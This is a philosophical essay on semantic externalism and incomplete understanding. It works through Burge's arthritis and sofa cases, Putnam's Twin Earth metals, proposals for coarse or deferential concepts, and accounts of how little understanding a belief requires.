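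A dictionary would not help A, because he already knows what it says and thinks it is wrong. Burge called this a case of "nonstandard theory", not incomplete understanding, and said that A may be familiar with both common and expert opinion. Sawyer contrasts him with someone who applies "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs as well as to sofas, and so has an incomplete grasp of the concept. A can tell sofas from other things perfectly well, so he more plausibly grasps the concept fully but has a bad theory of what sofas are.

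Burge argued that A can understand "sofa" and still doubt that sofas are for sitting on. In his view, competent speakers arrive at a definition by reflecting on typical examples. They can describe the examples wrongly, even when they all agree, so a person who understands the word can reasonably doubt the definition. People can form odd theories about almost anything, and Burge thought he could adapt the argument to any concept of physical objects, events, stuffs or properties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later traced his arguments to the fact that people can think about things in the world without knowing everything about them.

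The sofa case gives externalists a second argument, one that does not depend on premise 1. It does not prove that the patient has the concept of arthritis, because A's position differs from the patient's. The sofa case also changes the kind of externalism that externalists are defending. A and B differ partly because the objects around them differ, and Burge concluded that social practice often does not ultimately determine what people think. Sawyer considers the worry that this is no longer social externalism, but replies that the name hardly matters, since an internalist has to reject the conclusion either way.

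### Does the argument cover beliefs in general?

McKinsey also objects that the arthritis case does not support the general conclusion many philosophers have drawn from it. He imagines Arthur, a doctor who researches joint diseases and has worked out the concept of arthritis for himself before anyone in his community has a word for it. Arthur believes that arthritis is painful, and this belief does not seem to depend on how anyone else talks. McKinsey concludes that Burge's case shows at most that content depends on the community when the thinker grasps a concept inadequately.

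Burge had tried to cover cases of full understanding by reversing his thought experiment. The patient now uses "arthritis" correctly, for ailments of the joints only. In the other community the word has a wider meaning, and he is surprised when his doctor tells him that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge remarked that the concept used there would not be the concept of arthritis. McKinsey finds it absurd that the patient should lose a concept he perfectly understands because other people use a word differently. He imagines someone who goes to bed early on the night a society of rheumatologists votes to widen the meaning of "arthritis", while everyone else hears the news on television and changes their usage. McKinsey thinks the sleeper surely still has the concept of arthritis the next morning.

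That is right about the sleeper, but he learned the word from people who used it only for ailments of the joints, and an externalist can say he still has the concept he got from them. In Burge's story, by contrast, the other community has used the word differently for the patient's whole life. McKinsey could answer that the patient might have formed the narrower concept on his own, as Arthur did, since he believes the condition occurs only in joints. The reversed case therefore gives externalism much less support than the original one.

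A better answer is that McKinsey's restricted conclusion still concedes a great deal. One pair like the patient and his double is enough to refute internalism as a view about all beliefs. McKinsey recognises this, but says that if Burge is right about the patient, internalists can still classify beliefs by adding a condition to the reports, such as "with complete understanding of all the concepts involved". But if hundreds of millions of people do not know what "arthritis" means, the same must be true of many other words, and many ordinary beliefs would fail this condition. The sofa case raises a further difficulty that McKinsey's discussion of the 1979 paper does not address. If Sawyer is right that A fully grasps the concept of a sofa, content can depend on a thinker's surroundings even when he understands the concept fully.

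Externalists can also accept much of what McKinsey says about Arthur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge allowed that people can get concepts without relying on their neighbours, including through contact with a kind of thing and theorising about it, and Arthur has done both. Arthur's concept of arthritis also depends on his concepts of joints and inflammation. Matthen reports Burge's view that the concepts we use in such descriptions themselves depend on relations to a wider environment. On this view, Arthur could have the concept of arthritis even if nobody else had a word for it, but he would still need some connection to the world outside him. McKinsey thinks that Arthur could have the same belief in a universe that contained nothing else. The arthritis case cannot settle that disagreement, because it varies only how other people use a word.

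## Does the speaker have a coarser concept instead?

Someone who rejects Burge's description of the patient could reply that the patient has a complete thought containing a concept of his own, and is wrong only about which English word expresses it. This is a bolder reply than saying that his thoughts are vague. If his concept is tharthritis, his belief about his thigh may well be true. The woman with the pan might likewise have a concept that covers several silvery metals, and be wrong only in thinking that "aluminium" is the word for it.

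The view that the speaker has a coarser concept instead is a minority one. According to Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can think with concepts they have not mastered. Bach, Crane and Segal are among those who disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, they hold that ordinary content is already narrow, so that exact internal duplicates always share it.

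### The same dispositions in two communities

A disposition, in this debate, is a tendency to say, do or infer something in particular circumstances. The patient has the same dispositions in both of Burge's communities, because Burge stipulated that his body and its history are the same in both. Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, argued that there is therefore no reason to think his concepts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his conclusion that the patient lacks the concept of arthritis in both communities and has the concept of tharthritis instead. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

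1. The patient has the same dispositions in both communities.
2. If his dispositions are the same, so are his concepts.
3. In the second community, where doctors apply "arthritis" to thighs as well, his concept is tharthritis.
4. So his concept is tharthritis in our community too.

Burge accepts the first and third steps but rejects the second, because he thinks concepts depend partly on other speakers. Even someone who accepts the second step has reason to doubt the third. The patient is disposed to withdraw his claim about his thigh as soon as a doctor objects, and his double in the other community would do the same if a doctor there objected. This disposition fits a concept such as "the disease that doctors call 'arthritis'" better than it fits tharthritis. The two men could share that concept, which would apply to arthritis here and to tharthritis there. Crane's point about dispositions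 therefore supports the claim that the men have the same concept, but not the claim that it is a coarse one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bach as arguing that the odd conclusions the patient would draw about "arthritis" are evidence that he has some other notion. For example, the patient takes a pain in his thigh as a sign of arthritis, which nobody with a full grasp of the concept would do. But people also draw odd conclusions from ordinary false beliefs. Someone who thinks that whales are fish will expect them to have gills, and we still say that he has false beliefs about whales. Bach therefore needs a reason beyond the odd inferences to treat the patient's error differently.

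Segal argues that arthritis just is an inflammation of the joints, so it is peculiar to say that someone who doesn't realise this has the concept. He thinks the patient's real belief is hard to put into English, because no English word applies to all and only the cases the patient would count as arthritis.

Segal also argued against Putnam from concepts of kinds that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, so nothing in the environment could have contributed to their concept in the way that H₂O is supposed to contribute to our concept of water. Yet the concept helped to explain what those chemists inferred and did. A thinker reasons in the same way whether or not the kind exists, so Segal suggested that we should describe all concepts of kinds without mentioning the environment. The example shows that people can have a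 concept of a kind without samples of it, but not that samples make no difference when people have them. It also gives no reason to think that Oscar's concept covers molybdenum as well as aluminium.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that Åsa Wikforss takes a similar view to Crane's, but her own summary suggests otherwise. Her *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors* describes two replies that an opponent of Burge might make. One is to accept that other speakers determine what the patient's word refers to, and to split his content into a public part and a private part. The other is to insist that he has his own "arthritis" concept and is saying something true. She finds neither very attractive. According to Sawyer, Wikforss's alternative is that content is narrow and has truth conditions but is not idiosyncratic, so a speaker who makes a mistake does not have a private concept that fits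 it. Wikforss argues against the idea that people can incompletely grasp their own concepts, which she thinks social externalism requires. Sorgiovanni, in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, denies that social externalism requires this.

### Is the patient like Mrs Malaprop?

Some speakers have the right thought but use the wrong word for it. Mrs Malaprop, in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the title of his 1986 paper on malapropisms from this line. He pointed out that hearers usually understand such speakers easily, because they adjust their interpretation as the conversation goes on. In his view, if the speaker reasonably intends hearers to take "epitaphs" to mean epithets, that is what the word means on that occasion. He concluded that communication can succeed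 without speaker and hearer sharing conventions they learned in advance.

If the patient's "arthritis" is a malapropism for "tharthritis", the doctor should interpret it as "tharthritis". But Mrs Malaprop already has the concept of an epithet, which she could explain in other words, and if corrected she could say that she had meant epithets all along. The patient has no other word to fall back on, and he expects the doctor to take "arthritis" in the usual way. Davidson's account interprets words by how the speaker intends the hearer to understand them, so it gives the coarse view little support here.

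### A concept of shadows and cracks

A case from perception is a better model for the coarse view. Burge imagined a person who often sees small shadows on a gently coloured surface and occasionally sees a small crack that looks the same. The philosopher Katalin Farkas calls him Sebastian. He never tries to tell the two apart and isn't disposed to, even by touch. In a second situation, peculiar optical laws prevent such shadows from being visible, and Sebastian sees a crack whenever he would have seen a shadow. His internal states are the same in both situations. Burge held that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in the first situation and the concept of a crack in the second.

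Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, argues that Sebastian acquires the same concept in both cases. She uses Segal's term for it, *crackdow*, and says it applies to shadows and cracks alike. She adds that it does not mean "shadow or crack", since Sebastian makes no such distinction. We can divide horses into stallions, mares and geldings, but that does not give our concept of a horse three parts.

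Farkas supports this by asking what would follow if Burge were right. Suppose one person has seen only cracks less than half a centimetre deep, another has seen only cracks between half a centimetre and a centimetre deep, and neither cares about the difference. It would be absurd to say that they have different concepts, one of shallow cracks and the other of deep cracks. The same goes for people who happen to have seen only cold cracks or only old ones. She concludes that a feature enters into someone's concept only if it matters to them in some way, not just because it "happens to be there" in everything they have come across.

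Oscar and Twin Oscar, who cannot tell aluminium from molybdenum, seem to be in much the same position as Sebastian. If we follow Farkas's treatment of Sebastian, they share a concept that covers both metals, which we can call *moluminium*. It is not the concept of being either aluminium or molybdenum, because that would require separate concepts of the two metals, which neither man has.

But being unable to distinguish two things is different from not caring whether they differ, and Farkas's discussion of water depends on this difference. She says that if Oscar and Twin Oscar regard the underlying structure of water as unimportant, H₂O and XYZ fall under one concept. If they instead intend "water" to apply to whatever has the same structure as the liquid around them, the word's extension differs between the planets. Farkas thinks an internalist can accept this, just as everyone accepts that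 "I" refers to different people when different people say it.

The same choice arises for metals. A small child may call anything silvery "aluminium" and see no point in finer distinctions. We can reasonably describe the child's concept as moluminium, or something coarser still. Most adults assume that metals differ in ways they cannot see, and they would want to know if a shop had sold them the wrong one. Farkas's argument gives no reason to say that their concept ignores the difference.

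### Three pans on two planets

The two descriptions of Oscar differ on particular pans. Suppose he and Twin Oscar can each recognise their steel pans, because a magnet sticks to those and not to the others. The table shows whether each man's thought is true when he looks at a pan and sincerely says "this is aluminium".

| The pan is | Earth, public concept (aluminium) | Earth, coarse concept (moluminium) | Twin Earth, public concept (molybdenum) | Twin Earth, coarse concept (moluminium) |
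|---|---|---|---|---|
| aluminium | true | true | false | true |
| molybdenum | false | true | true | true |
| steel | false | false | false | false |

If the two men have the public concepts, their thoughts differ in truth value for two of the three pans, although the men are alike inside. If they have the coarse concept instead, their thoughts always have the same truth value, as an internalist wants. For each man, the two readings differ on only one pan, the molybdenum one for Oscar and the aluminium one for Twin Oscar. That kind of pan is rare on his planet, which helps to explain why a speaker's everyday behaviour is poor evidence for one reading over the other.

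Now suppose Oscar has bought a molybdenum pan by mistake and says "this is aluminium". A metallurgist tells him it's molybdenum. If Oscar's thought contained the public concept, he had a false belief about the pan and the metallurgist has corrected it. If his thought contained the coarse concept, his belief about the pan was true and he can keep it, and he was wrong only in thinking that English speakers would call such a pan "aluminium".

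Even on the coarse reading, the correction teaches Oscar something about the world as well as about English. He learns that there are two metals where he had thought there was one, and this gives him finer concepts. Czarnecki's *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* sets out a similar interpretation of the arthritis case, on which neither the patient's belief about his thigh nor his belief about his knees was about arthritis before the correction, and the correction essentially changed his understanding. An internalist can therefore explain why Oscar is surprised, but it is harder to explain why he would say "I was wrong about the pan". On the coarse reading, saying this is a second mistake, this time about his own earlier belief.

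### Disagreement, testimony and learning

Externalists can support the point about disagreement with a case in which nobody is an expert. Oscar says that a pan is aluminium and his neighbour says that it isn't. If his concept is moluminium and hers covers only aluminium and titanium, both could be right about a molybdenum pan. But the sensible way to settle their disagreement would be to send the pan to a laboratory. Both would accept the result, and one of them would admit to having been wrong. This counts against the reply an internalist might give, that they disagree only about how to use the word, because a dictionary could settle that.

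Testimony makes the difficulty worse. Oscar picks up a molybdenum pan in a shop and asks whether it is aluminium. The assistant, who knows her stock, truthfully says no. If Oscar understands her answer through his coarse concept, he comes to believe, falsely, that the pan is not moluminium, even though he heard her correctly and had good reason to trust her. On the public reading, he simply learns that the pan is not aluminium. An internalist can reply that people with slightly different concepts understand each other well enough most of the time, and that such a pan is rare on Earth. This is a fair point about how often the problem arises, but half-informed speakers learn more by asking people who know, and on the coarse view this can fail just when the distinction matters.

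Frances raises a related problem for separating what a speaker's words express from the concept he has in mind. For centuries before chemists understood gold, people said that gold was yellow, and Frances asks why they could not also believe what they could say. The same question arises in the molybdenum row of the table. If Oscar speaks English, he says something false about the pan while thinking something true, without any slip of the tongue. If his word means moluminium in his own idiolect, his words match his thought, but then the shop assistant misunderstood his question.

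### A speaker who knows both words

So far Oscar has had only one of the two words. Suppose that Mary knows both "aluminium" and "molybdenum", but only as names of silvery metals that people make pans from. She couldn't tell the metals apart, and apart from their names she associates the same things with both, but she believes that they are different metals. Putnam was in the same position with elms and beeches, and Mary's case is a hard test for the coarse view.

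If both words express the same concept, Mary believes that moluminium is a different metal from moluminium, which is a contradiction. We can also take her belief to be that no aluminium thing is a molybdenum thing:

∀x (aluminium(x) → ¬molybdenum(x)).

Putting the coarse concept in both places gives

∀x (moluminium(x) → ¬moluminium(x)).

This can be true only if nothing is moluminium, so it contradicts her belief that she owns a moluminium pan. But Mary isn't confused. She is right that the metals are different, and she could have learned that from a shop that sells both.

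Segal in particular cannot say that Mary has one concept for both "aluminium" and "molybdenum". Buckley shows in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions* that Segal's argument relies on what he calls the Fregean Principle of Difference. If a rational person accepts a sentence but rejects or suspends judgement on another that differs only in one term, that person associates different concepts with the two terms. The patient accepts "I have arthritis in my thigh" and rejects "I have an inflammation of the joints in my thigh", so he must have two concepts. A medical expert has one concept for both expressions, so Segal concluded that the patient's concept of arthritis is not the expert's. When Mary accepts "this pan is aluminium" and rejects "this pan is molybdenum", she must also have two concepts by the same principle.

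If the speaker has two concepts, we still have to say what each applies to. If each applies to both metals, her belief that aluminium and molybdenum are different metals is no longer formally contradictory, but it is still false, and so is her belief that no aluminium thing is a molybdenum thing. If one concept applies only to aluminium and the other only to molybdenum, something has to connect each concept to its metal.

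John Searle, who defended the view that meanings are in the head, answered Putnam's example of elms and beeches in *Intentionality* (1983). He argued that Putnam's concept of an elm cannot be exactly the same as his concept of a beech, because Putnam knows that elms are not beeches. Searle is right about this, and the same is true of Mary. But "elms are not beeches" and "beeches are not elms" amount to the same thing, so knowing this does not determine which concept is of elms. Putnam's double on a planet where the words are switched would know the same thing in the same words.

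In *Where After All Are the Meanings?*, Wenzel defends Searle's general view that a speaker sets conditions that a thing must satisfy to be what she means, even when she can't tell whether anything satisfies them. The phrase "the murderer of Brown" picks out whoever murdered Brown, even if nobody finds out who did it. A detective has enough in mind to begin a search and to recognise a solution. Putnam also has enough in mind to begin a search, since he can ask a botanist. But if he has nothing else to distinguish elms from beeches, he has to ask about the trees called "elms". The word itself would then be part of what sets the condition.

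Another solution is to treat each concept as a mental file, a store in which a thinker keeps information about one thing. Mary has a file for "aluminium" and a file for "molybdenum", and both contain "silvery metal, good for pans". She can rationally think that the two files concern different metals, just as someone can keep separate notes on two strangers while knowing the same few facts about each. Files explain how Mary can have two concepts containing the same information, but they do not by themselves explain what the files are about. Frances makes a similar point about using "concept" to mean a particular item in one person's head. Alf, his confused medical student, might well have two such items, but the argument over externalism is about concepts that different people can share.

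If a file is about the metal its information originally came from, its content depends on the thinker's surroundings, as externalists say. If it is about everything that fits its information, each of Mary's files is about both metals.

The third option is to include a reference to other speakers in the concept's content. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers treats deferential uses of words separately from other uses. His approach suggests that Mary's concept of aluminium has a descriptive content such as "the metal experts here call 'aluminium'", while her concept of molybdenum has one such as "the metal experts here call 'molybdenum'". These contents differ, and on Earth each picks out the right metal.

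The theory behind this is two-dimensional semantics. As *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* presents it, the content of a concept C is a function I_C(V, W). V is a way the world could be, for all we know without investigating it, and W is a possible world. The function gives the extension that C has in W on the assumption that V is how things actually are. For Mary's concept of aluminium we would have:

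- I(Earth, W) = all the aluminium in W
- I(Twin Earth, W) = all the molybdenum in W.

Mary's double on Twin Earth has the same function, so this kind of content is narrow. The concept Mary expresses by "molybdenum" has a different function, with the two results reversed. Her belief that the metals differ is therefore consistent, and true on both planets.

This reply handles Mary's case better than the other two, but it gives up the coarse concept. On Earth her concept of aluminium applies only to aluminium, so if Oscar's concept is like hers, his thoughts have the truth values in the table's public columns. He and Twin Oscar share a way of getting from a community to a metal, but not a concept that covers both metals.

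The description also raises doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main objection to descriptive theories of narrow content is that the words in the description may themselves have broad content. "Metal" and "expert" could be open to arguments like Burge's, and replacing them with further descriptions may only postpone the problem. A young child can also ask whether a spoon is aluminium without having thought about experts or what they call things. And a French speaker who knows elms only as the trees experts call "ormes" would have a different descriptive content from Putnam's, although both might wonder whether elms lose their leaves in winter. Chalmers could reply that their concepts still have the same extension, and that the description is only an attempt to put into words something a thinker need not be able to state.

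### Can one speaker have both contents?

Perhaps the speaker has both concepts. In a passage the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, Burge conceded that someone who incompletely understands an attitude has "some other content that more or less captures his understanding". The encyclopedia counts this against him, since if the patient has the concept of tharthritis, there is little reason to insist that he also has the concept of arthritis.

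That does not follow, because people often have several beliefs about one thing. The woman can believe that her pan is aluminium and also that it is the light, silvery metal people make pans from. If the pan turns out to be titanium, the first belief is false but the second may be true, and she can give up the first and keep the second. People do something similar when someone corrects them. The patient takes back "I have arthritis in my thigh" but still thinks that something painful is wrong there, perhaps something like the trouble in his wrists. If he had both beliefs all along, that explains why he gives up one and keeps the other.

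Burge later drew a distinction that allows for both, which Buckley explains as the difference between a concept and a person's conception of it. A word's *translational meaning* is the concept it expresses, which an exact translation would preserve. Its *explicational meaning* is what the speaker would say, on reflection, if asked what the word meant, like an entry in a personal dictionary. The patient's entry for "arthritis" is wrong, but when he uses the word, it still expresses the concept of arthritis. Buckley uses the distinction to answer Segal. When the patient accepts one sentence and rejects the other, the test shows that he has different entries for "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints". It would show that the concepts themselves differ only if people could always tell by reflection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, which the philosopher Joseph Owens denies.

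Briscoe sees no need for two kinds of meaning within one person's idiolect. He holds that a word's meaning in a speaker's idiolect never goes beyond her understanding of it, even if she understands the public word badly. This does not support the coarse view for metals, since on his account the woman can limit "aluminium" to the metal of her own pan. His position would be more helpful to an internalist about "arthritis", where no shared structure can make up for a mistake about the definition.

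In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), Brian Loar used the way we report beliefs to argue for two kinds of content. In his example, a man belongs to two English-speaking communities and hasn't noticed that "arthritis" means arthritis in one and tharthritis in the other. He thinks "I have arthritis in my ankle". People in the first community can truly report that he believes he has arthritis, and people in the second that he believes he has tharthritis. But it is natural to say that he has only one belief, because he thinks about his ankle in one way and draws one set of conclusions. Loar concluded that a single psychological content can fall under two public reports, so the difference between the reports does not show a difference in how the man thinks.

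The converse happens too. Saul Kripke's Pierre grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English there without translating, and concludes "London is not pretty", never realising that it is the same city. His two beliefs, as reported, contradict each other, but he could not discover this by reflection alone. Many philosophers conclude that ordinary reports leave out something about how the world seems to Pierre. Robert Stalnaker agrees, but objects that the way the world is according to a thinker may depend on causes and other people as much as our reports do. Loar's argument shows that public reports don't capture everything about a state of mind, but a further argument is needed to show that what they leave out is narrow.

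Loar's psychological content is not obviously the coarse concept either. One influential approach describes such content by its *conceptual role*, the part a state plays in reasoning and decision-making. The philosopher Ned Block, who proposed this approach, left open whether a conceptual role is a kind of content, since it does not by itself determine when a belief would be true. If Oscar and Twin Oscar share only a conceptual role, their shared state is neither true nor false of a molybdenum pan until we add facts about their surroundings, whereas moluminium is true of such a pan on either planet. Someone who accepts two kinds of content can therefore accept the shared role and still deny that either man has a concept covering both metals.

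Philosophers usually want a shared content because it would explain behaviour. Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that beliefs cause actions because of their contents, and that a thing's causal powers must depend only on the thing itself. Oscar and Twin Oscar would do the same things in the same surroundings, so on this view they should have the same content in whatever sense matters for explaining action. Burge replied that we often identify causal powers by a thing's normal environment. A heart and an organ for pumping waste would be different organs even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Fodor later abandoned the idea that narrow content was important for psychology.

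## How little understanding is enough?

Oscar, Mary and Burge's arthritis patient all know a fair amount about the words they half-understand. We can imagine speakers who know less and less, ending with a parrot that squawks "aluminium" and knows nothing about the word. At some point in this series, a speaker stops understanding the word even partially. He may also stop having beliefs that contain the concept the word conventionally expresses, but this need not happen at the same point.

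### Stereotypes and minimum competence

In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) approached the question by asking how people teach each other words. If a man doesn't know what "tiger" means, someone can usually tell him in a sentence or two. She can say that a tiger is a big, fierce cat with stripes, and he can then use the word more or less as others do. She doesn't have to tell him everything zoologists know about tigers, or even everything she believes about them. Putnam called such a simplified description of a normal member of a kind a *stereotype*.

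A stereotype does not have to be true. If all lemons turned blue tomorrow, people would say in surprise that lemons had turned blue, and the stereotype of "lemon" would still be a yellow fruit. The word's meaning would change only later, once people came to associate it with blue fruit. So a speaker has to know which description goes with the word, but does not have to believe it.

Putnam proposed that almost every word has a few "core facts" of this kind. Nobody can teach the normal use of a word without conveying them, and for many words they are enough to teach at least an approximate use. He called this an empirical hypothesis but supported it with examples, not experiments.

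For words like "aluminium", he counted both the stereotype and the extension among the core facts. He imagined a spaceship of English speakers who arrive on a distant planet with some aluminium and some molybdenum. None of them remembers how to tell the metals apart, and they guess wrong. From then on, "aluminium" means molybdenum in their community, although they all have the normal stereotype. A labelled sample or any reliable test would have prevented this, as the division of linguistic labour does on Earth.

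In later work, Putnam set two conditions for having *acquired* a word. Other speakers must find the person's use of it acceptable, and his place in the world and in his community must give the word its normal extension when he uses it. Someone who points to a snowball and asks if it is a tiger does not meet the first condition, nor does someone who thinks tigers are a kind of clothing and asks for one in his size. A person who knows that tigers are large cats but not that they have stripes knows part of the meaning.

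Putnam thought that communities set this minimum, and set it differently for different words. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. Another community might require speakers to tell the two trees apart, and Putnam, who couldn't, would then fail to meet its standard for "elm".

A speaker can fall below Putnam's minimum without changing what the word applies to. Putnam described a speaker who knows only that tigers are physical objects. When he says "tigers have mass" or "give me a tiger", the word still applies to tigers, but nobody would say that he knows what it means. The minimum is therefore a standard for understanding a word, and it can't be used to decide whether the speaker's beliefs contain the concept of a tiger.

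In *Some Remarks on Putnam's Contributions to Semantics* (2013), Burge credited Putnam with recognising how little a competent speaker needs to be able to explain about such words. Pritchard's *Knowing the Meaning of a Word* (2017) defends a modified version of a more traditional view, that knowing a word's meaning is having a concept that determines the word's extension. Ruth Millikan has criticised this view, but Pritchard replies that her arguments concern a different, extra-linguistic notion of extension.

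### Orangutans and Feynman

Burge's example of too little understanding is a man who speaks English well but thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. He says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. He believes he has been drinking a fruit drink that people call "orangutan", so it would be misleading to report that he believes he has been drinking apes.

A case in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* seems to show the opposite. Kripke observed that many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a famous physicist. That description also fits many others, including Murray Gell-Mann, so it can't be what connects the name to Feynman. Yet people who know only this can still ask a question about Feynman, such as when he died.

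Kripke's explanation was a *chain of communication*. Parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. A speaker later in the chain refers to the person first given the name, even if he has forgotten where he heard it. But each speaker has to intend to refer to the same person as the speaker he learned the name from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain.

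A chain like this cannot by itself explain why we treat the two cases differently. The man with the fruit drink also got his word from speakers who got it from people who used it for apes, and he probably intends to use it as they do. One difference is that he is wrong about what sort of thing an orangutan is, while Kripke's speaker knows that Feynman was a person and a physicist. Another is that the first man could be talking about the drink on his breakfast table instead.

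A third speaker helps separate these two explanations. He overhears the word "orangutan", has no idea what it means, and asks "What's an orangutan?" He is plausibly asking about orangutans, just as Putnam would be asking about elms if he asked what their leaves look like. If so, a large enough mistake about a word can be a greater obstacle to thinking with it than complete ignorance, because the ignorant man has nothing else in mind.

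Speakers may also need to know less to use a name than to use other words. Putnam pointed out that a person can use the name "Sanders" correctly while knowing nothing about its bearer except that people call him that. But a person can use "tiger" correctly only by luck unless he knows a good deal about tigers or about the usual idea of them.

### The pupil who repeats his teacher's sentence

The French philosopher François Recanati discussed an example in the 1990s that is a useful test of how little understanding a belief requires. A teacher tells her class that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche is a figure of speech that names a part to mean the whole, or the whole to mean a part, as when a farmer calls his workers "hands". One pupil doesn't know what the word means, but he trusts his teacher, so he repeats the sentence at home.

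By Putnam's standard, the pupil has not acquired the word "synecdoche". Putnam held that some words, such as "bachelor", have a strict definition that a speaker must know to acquire them, and "synecdoche" seems to be one of these words. But the pupil might still believe what his teacher told him.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber had already developed an account of half-understood beliefs. He called an idea *semi-propositional* if the person who holds it hasn't worked out exactly what it says, so that it could be any of several propositions. People can accept an idea like this by placing it inside a belief that they do understand. In one of Sperber's examples, a schoolgirl learns from her teacher that there are male and female plants. She associates "male" and "female" with people and sees nothing similar in plants, but she trusts the teacher and accepts the statement. On this account, the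 pupil's belief has roughly the form

What my teacher said is true: "Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches".

The pupil fully understands the outer part and has a good reason to believe it. Sperber used the idea to explain how sensible people can sincerely hold religious beliefs that look irrational to an outsider. These people have good reason to trust the source, even if they can't say precisely what the belief means.

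Recanati wanted to credit the pupil with more than this. He proposed that people can use a word, in speech or in thought, with a *deferential operator*, which he wrote as

R_x(σ).

Here σ is a word and x is the person or community the speaker relies on. The whole expression has whatever content σ has when x uses it. The pupil therefore believes that Cicero's prose is full of R_teacher(synecdoches). His teacher uses the word for synecdoches, so his belief has the same content as hers, although he grasps that content only through her.

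Recanati modelled the operator on words such as "I". When Ann says "I am tired", she uses a rule about who is speaking to pick out a person, but the rule isn't part of what she says, which is only that Ann is tired. Similarly, the pupil's belief is about Cicero's prose, not about the teacher, and it could have been true even if she had never existed. This gives the operator an advantage over a translation such as "Cicero's prose is full of what my teacher calls 'synecdoches'", which would have been false if she had used the word for something else.

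On Sperber's account, the pupil who looks the word up moves from a vague idea to a definite one, whereas on Recanati's he comes to understand directly something he already believed. Recanati's description fits better with what the pupil would probably say, that he now knows what his teacher had told him.

But the operator works only if the pupil relies on a particular person or community. Suppose the teacher mistakenly uses "synecdoche" for any metaphor. Then the pupil believes that Cicero's prose is full of metaphors if x is the teacher, but full of synecdoches if x is the community of English speakers. He has probably never thought about which of them he is relying on. And if the teacher is only repeating somebody else, her word has a content only if that person's does, so eventually there has to be a speaker who uses the word without the operator.

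### Having a concept and getting credit for it

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke allowed for speakers like the pupil by distinguishing two sets of conditions, which Greenberg describes in detail. A *possession condition* specifies what it takes to master a concept fully. It lists steps in thought that the thinker must find "primitively compelling", meaning that they strike him as right without his having to derive them from anything else. To master the concept expressed by "and", for example, a thinker must find the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold" compelling in this way.

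*Attribution conditions* are weaker. They specify when it is correct to say that someone has a belief containing the concept, even if he has not mastered it. Peacocke thought three of them were enough:

1. He is willing to assert sincerely a sentence that contains the word, or a translation of it.
2. He has some minimal knowledge of the kind of thing the word refers to, such as that "red" is a word for a colour.
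3. He defers to other members of his language community in using the word.

The pupil meets the first and third conditions. If he knows that a synecdoche is a figure of speech, he presumably meets the second too, so we can credit him with the belief. If he knows only that prose can be full of synecdoches, he might think they are spelling mistakes, and it is doubtful whether he knows enough. The man with the fruit drink does not meet the second condition, which agrees with Burge's verdict.

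Kent Bach accepts that people can incompletely understand words, but objects to the idea that someone can have a concept and incompletely understand it. He sees nothing more to understanding a concept than possessing it (quoted in Rattan 2010, *Intellect and Concept*). Rattan develops the objection with someone who doubts the usual definition of a valid argument, that its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. This person is thinking about the concept of validity, and it seems that he must already have the concept to reflect on it. A mistake at this stage would then not show that his grasp of the concept was incomplete.

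The objection works best against the view that understanding a concept means being able to define it. Peacocke's possession conditions don't require definitions, because a person can find a step in thought compelling without being able to say why. Greenberg also points out that "having a concept" can mean either having thoughts that contain the concept or having mastered it. Anyone who thinks the first requires the second has to argue for it.

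### Must a speaker accept any particular inference?

Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that there is no inference a speaker must accept in order to understand a word. He described a man called Peter who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that seems impossible to reject.

In standard logic, the sentence has the form

∀x (vixen(x) → vixen(x)),

and it is true even if there are no vixens. Peter has a different theory of "every". He thinks that "every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. He has also fallen for a conspiracy theory according to which foxes do not exist and all the evidence for them is fake. It follows from his two beliefs that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

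Peter is wrong about foxes and, most logicians would say, about "every". But he learned English in the normal way and formed both opinions later. He uses "every" like anyone else in almost all conversations. When he argues with logicians, he offers reasons and understands theirs. Williamson concluded that Peter understands all the words in the sentence and disagrees with other people about whether it is true. He thought he could describe a similar person for any inference philosophers might require for understanding a word, since a speaker can make up for one odd opinion by being competent with the word in other ways.

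Williamson could also point to a real example. *Modus ponens*, the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", is perhaps the best candidate for an inference that everyone who understands "if" must accept. In 1985, however, the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample. Before the American election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Logicians disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the example, but none of them thinks that McGee doesn't understand "if".

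Philosophers who tie understanding to inference can reply that people can find a step compelling and still refuse to take it. Peacocke required only that a thinker find certain steps compelling. McGee probably finds modus ponens as compelling as anyone does, but in a few cases he doesn't follow it because of his theory. Peter may similarly feel that "Every vixen is a vixen" has to be true. Greenberg, who doesn't defend this approach, agrees that a person can have a disposition even if something regularly prevents him from acting on it.

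This is a good reply about McGee, but less convincing as a general defence. Suppose Peter has held his theory for so long that the sentence no longer strikes him as true even for a moment. He would still use "every" normally the rest of the time, and his friends would have no trouble talking to him. It would be strange to say that he stopped understanding an everyday word on the day the feeling went away.

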